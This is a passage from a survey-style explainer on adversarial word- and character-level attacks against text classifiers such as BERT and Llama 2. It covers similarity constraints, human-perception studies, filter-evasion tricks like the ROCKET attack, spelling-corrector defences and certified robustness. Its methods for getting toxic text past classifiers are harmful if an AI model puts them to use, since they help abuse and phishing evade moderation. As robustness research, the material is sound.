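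An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants labelled edited reviews positive or negative without seeing the originals. They gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's edits, 74.8% of PWWS's, 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and 55.4% of BAE's, compared with 88.8% of unedited reviews. Participants labelled TextFooler's edits about as accurately as unedited reviews, so most of its flips are still mistakes by the classifier. They did little better than guessing on BAE's edits, and many of its flips may be reasonable because the edit changed the review's sentiment or made it unclear.

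### Success rates under stricter limits

Hauser and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits step by step, always comparing the edited text with the original.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

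With the word-similarity limit at 0.70, raising the sentence limit from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the success rate by about half on AG News and two-fifths on Yelp. Raising the word limit from 0.70 to 0.80 then removed about a third of the remaining successes on AG News and more than half on Yelp. The paper describes even these limits as not particularly strong, and concludes that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

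They also propose a two-step defence. During training, they add copies of the texts with important words swapped for random neighbours in the embedding. At test time, they classify eight randomly altered versions of each text and add up the scores. With both steps, all the attacks they tested had success rates below 5%. But they applied the second step only after each attack had finished, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would face the whole system and could search for edits that survive it.

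Training on altered texts is meant to help with unfamiliar words. The words that TextFooler replaced in AG News stories appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. For BAE, the median fell from 617 to 4. But unfamiliar words can't explain every flip. BERT-Attack flipped 79% of the stories with common replacements, which appeared a median of 344 times. A rare word can also be a good synonym, and a classifier that fails on it has then made a real mistake.

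### A robust model or a weak search?

A success rate of 7.5% could mean that BERT resists nearly all permitted edits, that TextFooler fails to find the ones that work, or that few edits are permitted. The classifier is the same in every row of the table above, so changes in the model do not explain the fall in the success rate.

TextFooler's search can miss many successful attacks when there are many edits to choose from. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave several attacks the same list of up to five replacements per word, taken from HowNet and ranked by word similarity, and let each attack change at most 25% of the words. Against BERT, TextFooler's search succeeded on 33.8% of short film reviews. The paper's own method succeeded on 65.0% by keeping several partly edited texts at each step and looking ahead to choose the next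 word to change.

They also tested every permitted edit of up to four words on 200 texts from each dataset. The results are points on a curve of attackable samples against the number of words changed. Because this test was exhaustive, the points are exact for the given list of replacements, unlike those from a heuristic search.

| Words changed, at most | Short film reviews | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
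| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | not run | 93.6% |

Yang and colleagues did not have people check the replacements, so some of these flips may come from replacements that change the text's meaning. But the table shows that TextFooler can have a low success rate even when many edits would have worked.

The choice of search method matters much less under very strict limits. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average word in the counter-fitted embedding has 0.72 neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.9. Further constraints on part of speech and on the whole text can only lower the number of allowed replacements. With these constraints, the established search methods each flipped 17% to 22% of short film reviews, compared with nearly 100% without any constraints.

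A better search can still raise the success rate on longer texts, which offer more combinations to try. Under the same strict constraints on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues found a success rate of 33.7% with TextFooler's search and 47.2% with particle swarm optimisation. If a better search improved Hauser and colleagues' strictest Yelp result by the same proportion, it would rise from 11.1% to about 16%. That is still far below 91.4%, so the smaller number of permitted edits probably explains most of the drop.

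If no word in a text has a permitted replacement, the attack fails however fragile the classifier is, so a failed attack doesn't necessarily show that the classifier is robust. Berger and colleagues found signs of fragility where replacements did exist. They tried one randomly chosen permitted replacement per word, in random order, and kept those that moved the classifier towards a wrong label. This flipped 11.5% of the film reviews with about five queries each, more than half the success rate of the best search. They conclude that the constraints are too strict for comparing search methods and that the models are very brittle.

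The claim in the title *BERT is Robust!* holds better for random changes than for deliberately chosen ones. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random edits for each text, again changing at most 25% of the words. For 90.7% of IMDB reviews, BERT kept the correct label on more than 90% of these edits. But for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they attacked, their search found an edit that flipped BERT's label. Most reviews therefore have permitted edits that flip the label, but these are a small share of all permitted edits. Because they are rare, classifying several randomly altered versions of an attacked text can restore the correct label.

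The estimate that 96% to 99% of successes are invalid doesn't establish how many texts valid edits could flip either, because it covers only the edits that the attacks found. A text flipped by an invalid edit may also flip under a valid one that the attack never tried. Chiang and Lee, who set out to explain Hauser and colleagues' results, leave open whether a search restricted to real synonyms would find many flips or show that the models are robust.

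Some adversarial examples remain after people filter out those that no longer fit their original label. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set from 14 kinds of attack, including typos, added sentences and examples written by people. At least four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. A large version of ELECTRA scored an average of 41.7 on the finished test set, compared with 93.2 on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept examples from automated attacks only if they fooled both BERT and RoBERTa, so the score confirms that label-preserving flips exist but doesn't measure what share of ordinary texts have one.

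## Whether the distances match what readers notice

Attacks use computed distances because, as Raina and Gales point out, having people judge every edit would be slow and expensive. A distance can replace those judgments only if edits with a small distance also seem small to readers. Distances between word vectors catch opposites and unrelated words, but they miss bad grammar and words used in the wrong sense. Sentence distances often miss opposites. Neither was designed to measure whether a reader will suspect tampering.

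### Word vectors, synonyms and inflected forms

Chiang and Lee tested whether a cosine limit on word vectors can separate good replacements from bad ones. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories, they looked up synonyms and antonyms in WordNet, and separated synonyms that fit the sense used in the story from those for other senses. They added other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", and some random common and rare words. Then they measured how close each candidate is to the original word in the counter-fitted embedding.

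In each comparison, they mixed the true synonyms with one other kind of word and accepted every candidate whose cosine was above a threshold. Varying the threshold gives a curve of precision against recall for finding the true synonyms. The area under this curve is 1 if some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and about 0.5 if the cosine is no better than chance.

| True synonyms mixed with | Area under the curve |
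|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The high score for antonyms is expected, since counter-fitting deliberately pushes antonyms apart. The score for wrong senses is low because the embedding gives each word a single vector, so "recommend" has the same neighbours whether it means to praise something or to urge it. The score of 0.433 is below chance because other forms of a word lie closer to it than its synonyms do, which also explains TFAdjusted's wrong verb forms.

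A tighter threshold therefore doesn't select better synonyms. Suppose a review says "I highly recommend it", and the cosine similarities to "recommend" are 0.94 for "recommends", 0.78 for "commend", 0.75 for "urge" and 0.10 for "oppose" (the numbers are invented). A minimum of 0.50 rejects only "oppose". Raising the minimum to 0.90 also rejects "urge", which doesn't fit, and "commend", the only good replacement. That leaves only "recommends", which is ungrammatical in this sentence.

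Chiang and Lee found the same shift in real attacks. They classified the word replacements in successful edits of AG News stories by TextFooler, which requires a word cosine of at least 0.50, and by TFAdjusted, which requires at least 0.90. Both attacks targeted a BERT classifier.

| Replacement | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| True synonym | 399 (0.8%) | 53 (4.3%) |
| Synonym in another sense | 1,632 (3.3%) | 118 (9.6%) |
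| Other form of the same word | 2,471 (5.0%) | 530 (43.2%) |
| None of these | 45,008 (90.9%) | 526 (42.9%) |

The stricter limits eliminated almost 99% of the replacements in the last row, as expected from the high scores for random words. But they also eliminated 87% of the true synonyms, compared with 79% of the other word forms. TextFooler used about six other word forms for every true synonym, and TFAdjusted used ten. In one story, TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Other word forms made up a similar share of replacements against three other classifiers, at 39% to 42%.

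The last row overstates how many replacements are bad, because WordNet doesn't list every word that a reader would accept. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context, four times the share that WordNet lists as synonyms or forms of the same word. TFAdjusted also has a stricter sentence limit and a grammar checker, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of the word limit.

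### Sentence vectors and opposite meanings

To test sentence distances, Chiang and Lee took the stories TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using a single kind of replacement each time. They then used USE to compare the result with the original, but only within a 15-word window around the latest replacement, as TextFooler does.

Even with ten random common words in a story, the average cosine stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about the same as those for the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Scores within each kind varied so much that the distributions overlapped heavily after both one swap and eight.

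The scores are high partly because the swaps are spread out. An average AG News story has 39 words, so a 15-word window contains only about four of ten scattered swaps. When Chiang and Lee compared whole stories instead, the similarities were even higher.

An average near 0.80 is below TextFooler's default limit of 0.878 and far below TFAdjusted's 0.98, so a tight limit on sentence similarity can reject a text full of random words, but it can't separate "love" from "hate" in an otherwise unchanged review. If antonyms and synonyms have nearly the same distribution of scores, any threshold that rejects most antonyms also rejects most synonyms.

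The choice of encoder matters somewhat. Two smaller encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE, though at least one still confused the senses of a word. Two stronger general-purpose encoders behaved much like USE. Chiang and Lee suggest that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which is the kind of pair a word-swapping attack produces.

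### Attacking the constraint itself

When an attack succeeds under a sentence limit, the error may be in either the classifier or the encoder. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from SNLI in which the first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side and the second says that two men are sitting down. A classifier correctly predicts that the second follows from the first. When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction. But the USE cosine between the two versions is 0.93, which passes TextFooler's sentence limit, so the attack would count the new prediction as a mistake.

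Morris calls such an edit a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the model that enforces the constraint. A first-order example keeps the meaning and fools the classifier. To measure how easily second-order examples get past an encoder, Morris attacked the encoder directly, without using the classifier. The attack replaces at least three words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds if the similarity stays above the threshold.

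Morris ran this attack alongside an ordinary one that swaps in WordNet synonyms to flip a classifier. Both attacks reject words that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, finds much less likely than the original. For each threshold, Morris plotted the ordinary attack's success rate against the antonym attack's. A good constraint lets many ordinary attacks succeed before the threshold becomes loose enough for the antonyms. If $A$ is the area under this curve, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the highest success rates of the ordinary and the antonym attack, the encoder's score is

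$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{A}{s_1 s_2}.$$

ACCS stands for Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic. With an area of 0.105 and maximum success rates of 70% and 30%, for example, the score is 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. Dividing by the maximum rates puts encoders on a common scale from 0 to 1, even if the same cosine means different things for different encoders.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore on three classifiers for each of three datasets, attacking 100 texts at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the classifiers.

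| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.678 to 0.730 | 0.569 to 0.590 |
| SST-2 | 0.423 to 0.511 | 0.290 to 0.407 |
| Short film reviews | 0.383 to 0.466 | 0.382 to 0.448 |

USE scored higher in all nine cases, although the gap was as small as 0.001 for BERT on film reviews. Neither measure did especially well. In one SST-2 review, the antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", but the USE cosine between the two versions was still 0.92.

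BERTScore's poor result surprised Morris, because BERTScore had recognised true paraphrases better than USE among sentence pairs with many words in common. On PAWS, one such collection, the area under the curve of true against false positives was 0.662 for BERTScore and 0.608 for USE. Morris suspects that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. If so, requiring three antonyms favoured USE, and the ranking might differ for attacks that change a single word. BERTScore may also have done poorly because an attack searches for the pairs that a measure gets wrong, so a good average on ready-made pairs offers little protection.

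At any given threshold, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples may be first-order, meaning real mistakes by the classifier. But the comparison can't establish that, because the antonym attack needs three words with suitable antonyms, which many short texts lack, and nobody checked whether the ordinary attack's edits kept the meaning. Most of those edits may have changed it, since WordNet swaps often use the wrong sense of a word, as PWWS's swaps did.

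### What readers understood and suspected

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* surveyed 378 people with a three-part questionnaire. Participants first saw five edited and five unedited reviews, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, rated its clarity and decided whether a computer had altered it. They could then freely study four more edited reviews and, after learning how many words had been changed, tried to pick them out. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the edits preserved the meaning. All the reviews had at most 50 words.

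FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, and PSO uses particle swarm optimisation to search among replacement words from HowNet. CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words, and Kuleshov is another greedy word-swapping attack.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
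| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Unedited reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | not rated |

The three attacks with the best ratings for meaning, FGA, IGA and TextFooler, all take their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. Few of their edits changed readers' labels. This fits the score of 0.980 for antonyms, because replacements from an embedding that keeps opposites apart should rarely turn praise into criticism. BAE, which limits sentence distance but not word distance, tied with CLARE for last place on both measures.

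Readers suspected BAE's edits less often than TextFooler's, even though BAE's changed the sentiment far more often. The language model BAE uses can choose a word that reads naturally but reverses the meaning, and a reader who never sees the original has no reason to suspect an edit.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of the changed words. This is about twice the share they would have found by guessing, because the edits changed roughly a quarter of the words on average.

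Reviews with a larger share of changed words looked more suspicious, were harder to understand and kept less of their original meaning. But the share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the original label, or on what proportion of the changed words they found. A single swap can reverse a review's sentiment even when ten others would not. A limit on the number of edits can therefore make texts look less suspicious without making the flips any more valid.

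Unexpectedly, participants suspected a computer less often in edited reviews where they saw a grammatical error (44.6%) than in those where they saw none (73.0%). They may have taken mistakes as a sign of a human writer. If so, the bad verb forms that a strict word limit makes more likely could help an edited review pass as genuine.

### Grading suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) measured how strongly readers suspect that a computer has altered a text, which a yes-or-no question can't show. Crowd workers rated about 3,000 short film reviews from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The reviews included originals and versions edited by TextFooler, BAE, the older genetic attack and Pruthi, which introduces typing errors.

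| Reviews | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

The average scores for TextFooler and the genetic attack did not differ significantly from the average for unedited reviews. In the earlier survey, by contrast, participants suspected 60.3% of all edited texts and 21.4% of unedited ones. Tonni and colleagues bring the results closer together by counting any score above 1 as suspicion, which gives 71% for edited reviews. But the same rule gives 61% for unedited reviews, nearly three times the survey's figure.

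The number of edits better explains the survey's higher rate. The edited reviews in this study shared about 93% of their words with the originals, whereas the survey deliberately included many texts with up to 40% of their words changed. More edits made the survey's texts more suspicious. Applying either figure to an attack therefore requires knowing how much of the text the attack changes.

In the graded study, the usual similarity measures barely correlated with how suspicious readers found the texts. Tonni and colleagues compared the suspicion ratings with eleven scores, including overlap in words and phrases, BERTScore, and BLEURT, a measure trained on human ratings. The correlations ran from −0.138 to 0.023, where −1 would mean that suspicion falls in a straight line as similarity rises. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the suspicion ratings.

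These correlations probably understate the real relationship, because most edits were small, which leaves little variation in similarity, and because raters often disagreed. Of 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three. But disagreement can't fully explain the weak correlations, because Tonni and colleagues could predict the ratings fairly well from other information. They combined a BERT model that took the text as input with one that used 322 numerical features, including suspicion scores from GPT-4. On the texts with three ratings, the combined prediction correlated at 0.515 with the median rating.

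Suspicion also depends on what readers expect. When the instructions warned another group that most of the reviews were altered, average suspicion of unedited reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same as for edited reviews in the group without a warning.

Tonni and colleagues then used their predictor as a threshold, letting TextFooler accept only texts with a predicted suspicion of at most 2.5. They found a less suspicious version for 42 of the 61 edited reviews above that limit. For example, TextFooler had changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power", but with the new limit it produced "the struggles for power". In 18 of the 23 pairs tested, most judges thought the new version looked more human. The test is small, and the researchers chose the pairs partly by their predicted scores, but it shows that an attack can limit suspicion directly instead of relying on a similarity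 limit.

### Whether attackers need to hide their edits

Some attackers have no reason to hide their edits from readers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and have the insult understood. In their example, PWWS changes "toaster" to "wassailer" in a profane complaint about a toaster, which makes it nonsense. A real user would more likely put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end, edits that readers would notice but that leave the complaint understandable.

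They built an attack called ROCKET around such tricks. It inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters, splits words with spaces and adds distracting words. It has no imperceptibility threshold and uses only the classifier's decision, without a confidence score. They compared ROCKET with published attacks under the same restriction. The table gives results against BERT on a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, along with human ratings of how well toxic texts kept their abusive meaning after editing. DeepWordBug appears at two strength settings.

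| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Meaning kept, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, setting 5 | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, setting 25 | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The word-swapping attacks were the worst at preserving the abuse, although most of them are designed to stay close to the original meaning. An insult often depends on one word, and replacing it with a similar word can remove the insult. In the two DeepWordBug rows, the stronger attack's success rate was 29 percentage points higher, but readers found less of the meaning intact.

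Dropping the imperceptibility threshold didn't make every classifier easy to fool. On two collections of spam and legitimate email, ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% and 6.5% of the messages, and no other attack exceeded 2.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to hiding the confidence scores from the attacks and partly to distinctive features of the tasks. BERT, the only classifier they tested, was more than 99% accurate on these tasks.

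*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* takes the opposite view for text that people will read. In its example, an attack gets a fake news story past a detector by replacing real names with absurd ones, but the story poses little threat because readers would not believe it. Tonni and colleagues add the examples of phishing emails, whose recipients have often learned to look for clumsy writing, and fake reviews, which fail if customers dismiss them as machine-made.

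The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues rank preserving the message as highly as fooling the classifier, and they accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. They object to requiring small, fluent edits when this conflicts with getting the message through. Morris gives a separate reason to insist on preserving meaning, which applies whether or not anyone notices the edit. If an edit changes what a text means, there is no reason to expect the classifier to keep its old answer, and the new one may be correct.

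The purpose of an attack therefore determines which distance needs a tight threshold.

| Purpose | What must survive the edit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | The insult, as readers understand it | Tight on meaning, none on visible changes |
| Fake reviews and phishing | The message and the impression of a human writer | Tight on meaning and suspicion |
| Finding a classifier's mistakes | The correct label | Tight on changes that could alter the label, looser on typing errors |
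| Producing training data | The correct label | Tight on meaning, disputed for grammar and size |

Researchers disagree about how good adversarial examples need to be when they are used for training. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, considers invalid words and obvious grammatical errors acceptable only when the aim is to make a model more robust. But Chen and colleagues argue that keeping changes small matters for training because it needs high-quality examples. Morris and colleagues' retraining experiment gives some support to the second view, though it couldn't separate the effect of the edits' quality from that of their number. The best threshold may also depend on the errors in the texts a model will process. A classifier for customer messages has to handle typing mistakes, and a training set without any would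 not prepare it for them.

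## Counting character edits: attacks and proofs of robustness

The Levenshtein distance between two texts counts character edits, so an imperceptibility threshold on it is the largest number $k$ of edits permitted. Computing the distance requires no word embedding or sentence encoder. For $k = 1$, a computer can try every permitted edit, and for some classifiers researchers can prove that no edit within the threshold changes the prediction.

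Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, call a classifier $f$ $k$-robust at a text $S$ if

$$f(S') = f(S) \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ with } d_{\text{lev}}(S, S') \le k.$$

In other words, the text's minimum perturbation size is at least $k + 1$. The permitted set contains every text within $k$ edits, including misspelled and nonsensical ones.

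That set grows very fast. A text of 100 characters has 201 places to edit: the characters themselves and the 101 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of 96 symbols, an attacker can put any symbol in a place or leave it empty, which makes 97 choices. One edit therefore gives at most 201 × 97 = 19,497 candidates. The true number is slightly lower because some choices produce the same text. Doubling a letter, for instance, gives the same result whether the copy goes before or after the original. For an alphabet $\Gamma$ and a text of $|S|$ characters, the general limit is

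$$|\mathcal{S}_k(S)| \le \prod_{i=1}^{k} (|\Gamma| + 1)\,\bigl(2(|S| + i) - 1\bigr).$$

For the same 100 characters, the limit is about 384 million candidates at two edits and 7.6 trillion at three.

### Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, avoids most of these candidates by making one edit at a time. It first tests each place by inserting a space, or deleting the space if the place already holds one, and measures how much this raises the score of the strongest wrong label relative to that of the correct one. It keeps the 20 most promising places, tries every symbol in each, and makes the edit that raises this relative score most. If the prediction has not changed, it starts again from the edited text. For the 100-character text, a round takes about 201 + 20 × 97 = 2,141 queries instead of 19,497. Like other greedy attacks, Charmer can miss pairs of edits that work only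 together.

They allowed up to 20 edits per text on AG News and 10 on the other datasets. In QNLI, the classifier must decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. On these two and on MNLI, the attacks edited only one text of each pair. The third classifier is Llama 2, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, which they prompted to give a label. To save time, they attacked it with Charmer-Fast, which tries symbols in only one place per round. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of character edits.

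| Dataset | BERT, Charmer | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, Charmer | RoBERTa, TextFooler | Llama 2, Charmer-Fast | Llama 2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 98.51% / 3.68 | 78.98% / 53.18 | 96.88% / 3.73 | 84.48% / 52.45 | not reported | not reported |
| MNLI | 100% / 1.14 | 92.26% / 9.83 | 100% / 1.17 | 90.23% / 10.50 | not reported | not reported |
| QNLI | 97.68% / 1.94 | 80.64% / 23.42 | 97.86% / 2.20 | 76.01% / 25.74 | 93.51% / 2.40 | 64.04% / 18.03 |
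| RTE | 97.01% / 1.55 | 79.60% / 7.42 | 97.24% / 1.61 | 74.19% / 7.68 | 97.10% / 1.68 | 86.41% / 8.92 |
| SST-2 | 100% / 1.47 | 95.16% / 17.17 | 99.51% / 1.76 | 95.00% / 17.76 | 95.47% / 2.55 | 85.79% / 20.91 |

Every successful attack has an edit distance of at least 1, so a mean of 1.14 on MNLI implies that at most 14% of the pairs needed more than one edit to flip BERT's prediction. Charmer's success rate on MNLI would therefore be at least 86% under the tighter threshold of $k = 1$.

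For BERT on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that a separate run at $k = 1$ flipped 64.02% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. At $k = 10$, all of these sentences flipped. Since the overall mean was 1.47 edits, the 36% that did not flip at $k = 1$ needed about 2.3 edits on average, so roughly 89% or more of all the sentences must flip within two edits. An SST-2 sentence averages about 106 characters, so two edits change about 2% of them.

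### Characters or meaning

The comparison with TextFooler counts character edits, which Charmer is designed to limit and TextFooler is not. Replacing "superb" with "sumptuous" takes six character edits, the same as replacing it with "awful", while the misspelling "supperb" takes one. A threshold of five edits would reject both word swaps, although "sumptuous" roughly keeps the meaning. A limit on word distance would accept or reject the swaps by meaning, but it can't be applied to "supperb" unless the embedding contains that misspelling.

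The attacks rank differently depending on the measure. The table shows results for BERT on AG News. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here GPT-2.

| Attack | What it edits | Success rate | Mean character edits | Mean USE cosine | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 98.51% | 3.68 | 0.95 | 161 |
| Pruthi | Characters | 90.02% | 6.25 | 0.86 | 278 |
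| DeepWordBug | Characters | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.78 | 483 |
| BAE | Words | 17.09% | 15.07 | 0.97 | 78 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 29.90% | 20.66 | 0.93 | 118 |
| TextFooler | Words | 78.98% | 53.18 | 0.84 | 334 |

DeepWordBug makes the third-fewest character edits but has the lowest sentence similarity. BAE ranks fourth on character edits and first on both other measures, although human readers rated it among the worst attacks for preserving meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues warn especially against using perplexity. GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so any perplexity limit that allows the typo would also allow the reversed opinion.

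The means also depend on which texts each attack flips. On RTE with BERT, Charmer-Fast averages 1.36 edits and the full attack 1.55, because the fast version fails on harder texts that need more edits. The same effect may improve BAE's figures on AG News, since BAE flipped only 17% of the stories.

Some of Charmer's edits change the meaning. In one MNLI pair, Charmer changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched", removing the negation with a single replacement. In another, "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" became "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits". Other edits are harmless, such as "came into for$ce". Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim that Charmer preserves meaning, but their evidence is mainly USE similarity scores, which often stay high when the meaning is reversed. Chen and colleagues' human raters favoured character edits over word swaps, but they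 didn't rate Charmer's edits.

The choice of distance also affects which model looks more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with edits from either Charmer or TextGrad, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to replace words. They then attacked each model with Charmer at $k = 1$ and with TextFooler.

| Training | Accuracy before attack | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
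|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer's edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad's edits | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training against character edits cut Charmer's success rate by more than two-thirds but did not help against TextFooler. Training against word replacements helped against TextFooler but lowered accuracy more than training against character edits did. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training against word replacements also made BERT weaker against character edits, but the attack success rate rose only from 64.02% to 67.34%, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.87 points across their five training runs.

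### What a typo corrector assumes

One way to try to defend against character edits is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two published defences on SST-2. One, from Pruthi and colleagues, predicts the intended word for each misspelling. The other, from Jones and colleagues, maps words to a smaller set of codes, so that a word and its likely misspellings tend to share a code.

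The original tests of both defences assumed that an attacker edits each word at most once, keeps its first and last characters, leaves words of fewer than four characters alone, and uses only lowercase English letters. These rules make it likely that a reader can still recognise each word. They are pre-transformation constraints, so they shrink the permitted set without changing $k$.

With all five rules in place, Charmer succeeded on 96.65% of sentences against an undefended BERT, 70.34% against the spelling corrector and 0.96% against the word codes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then dropped one rule at a time.

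| Rule dropped | Success against the spelling corrector | Success against the word codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word at most once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Without the last of these rules, the attacker can also insert spaces and punctuation. Both defences split text into words at the spaces, so a space inside a word turns it into two. The spelling corrector changed "ch rming" to "cold running", and the word codes turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". A person would probably guess "charming" and "astounding" from the context.

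A spelling corrector can make an attack easier. With no rules restricting its edits, Charmer succeeded every time, using a mean of 1.28 edits against the spelling corrector and 1.47 against BERT alone. The corrector sometimes turns one wrong character into a different word, which changes the classifier's input more than the original error. The 0.96% success rate is weak evidence about robustness at a given number of edits, because the five rules exclude most of the edits that would work.

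### From a margin to a certified radius

When an attack fails, another edit might still have worked. A certificate rules this out for some texts by proving that no edit within a given distance can change the prediction. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which provides such certificates for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time.

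The proof starts from the margin, the score of the predicted label $y$ minus that of a rival label $\hat{y}$:

$$g_{y,\hat{y}}(S) = f_y(S) - f_{\hat{y}}(S).$$

The prediction stays the same as long as the margin over every rival is positive. Suppose one character edit can never change the margin by more than a number $G_{y,\hat{y}}$, called a Lipschitz constant. After $d$ edits, the margin is then at least $g_{y,\hat{y}}(S) - G_{y,\hat{y}}\,d$, which is positive whenever $d$ is smaller than $g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)/G_{y,\hat{y}}$. Edits come in whole numbers, so LipsLev rounds this ratio down and takes the smallest result over all rivals as the certified radius:

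$$k^\star(S) = \min_{\hat{y} \ne y} \left\lfloor \frac{g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)}{G_{y,\hat{y}}} \right\rfloor.$$

(If the ratio is exactly a whole number, a tie at that distance remains possible, but this hardly ever happens with real-valued scores.)

For example, suppose the classifier labels a news story Business.

| Rival label | Margin | Lipschitz constant | Ratio | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
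| World | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.70 | 2 |
| Sci/Tech | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Sports | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.70 | 4 |

The certified radius is 2, so no two character edits anywhere in the story can change the label. Three edits might, but the certificate doesn't cover that many.

To find the Lipschitz constant, LipsLev follows an edit through the network. Each character has an embedding vector, and one edit inserts a vector, deletes one or replaces one with another. The largest change this can cause is $M(\mathbf{E})$, the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between any two, whichever is larger. The convolutional layer can multiply the change by at most $M(\mathcal{K})$, the sum of the sizes of its filter matrices. The final layer multiplies it by at most the size of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. With one convolutional layer, the constant is the product

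$$G_{y,\hat{y}} = \lVert \mathbf{w}_y - \mathbf{w}_{\hat{y}} \rVert \cdot M(\mathcal{K}) \cdot M(\mathbf{E}).$$

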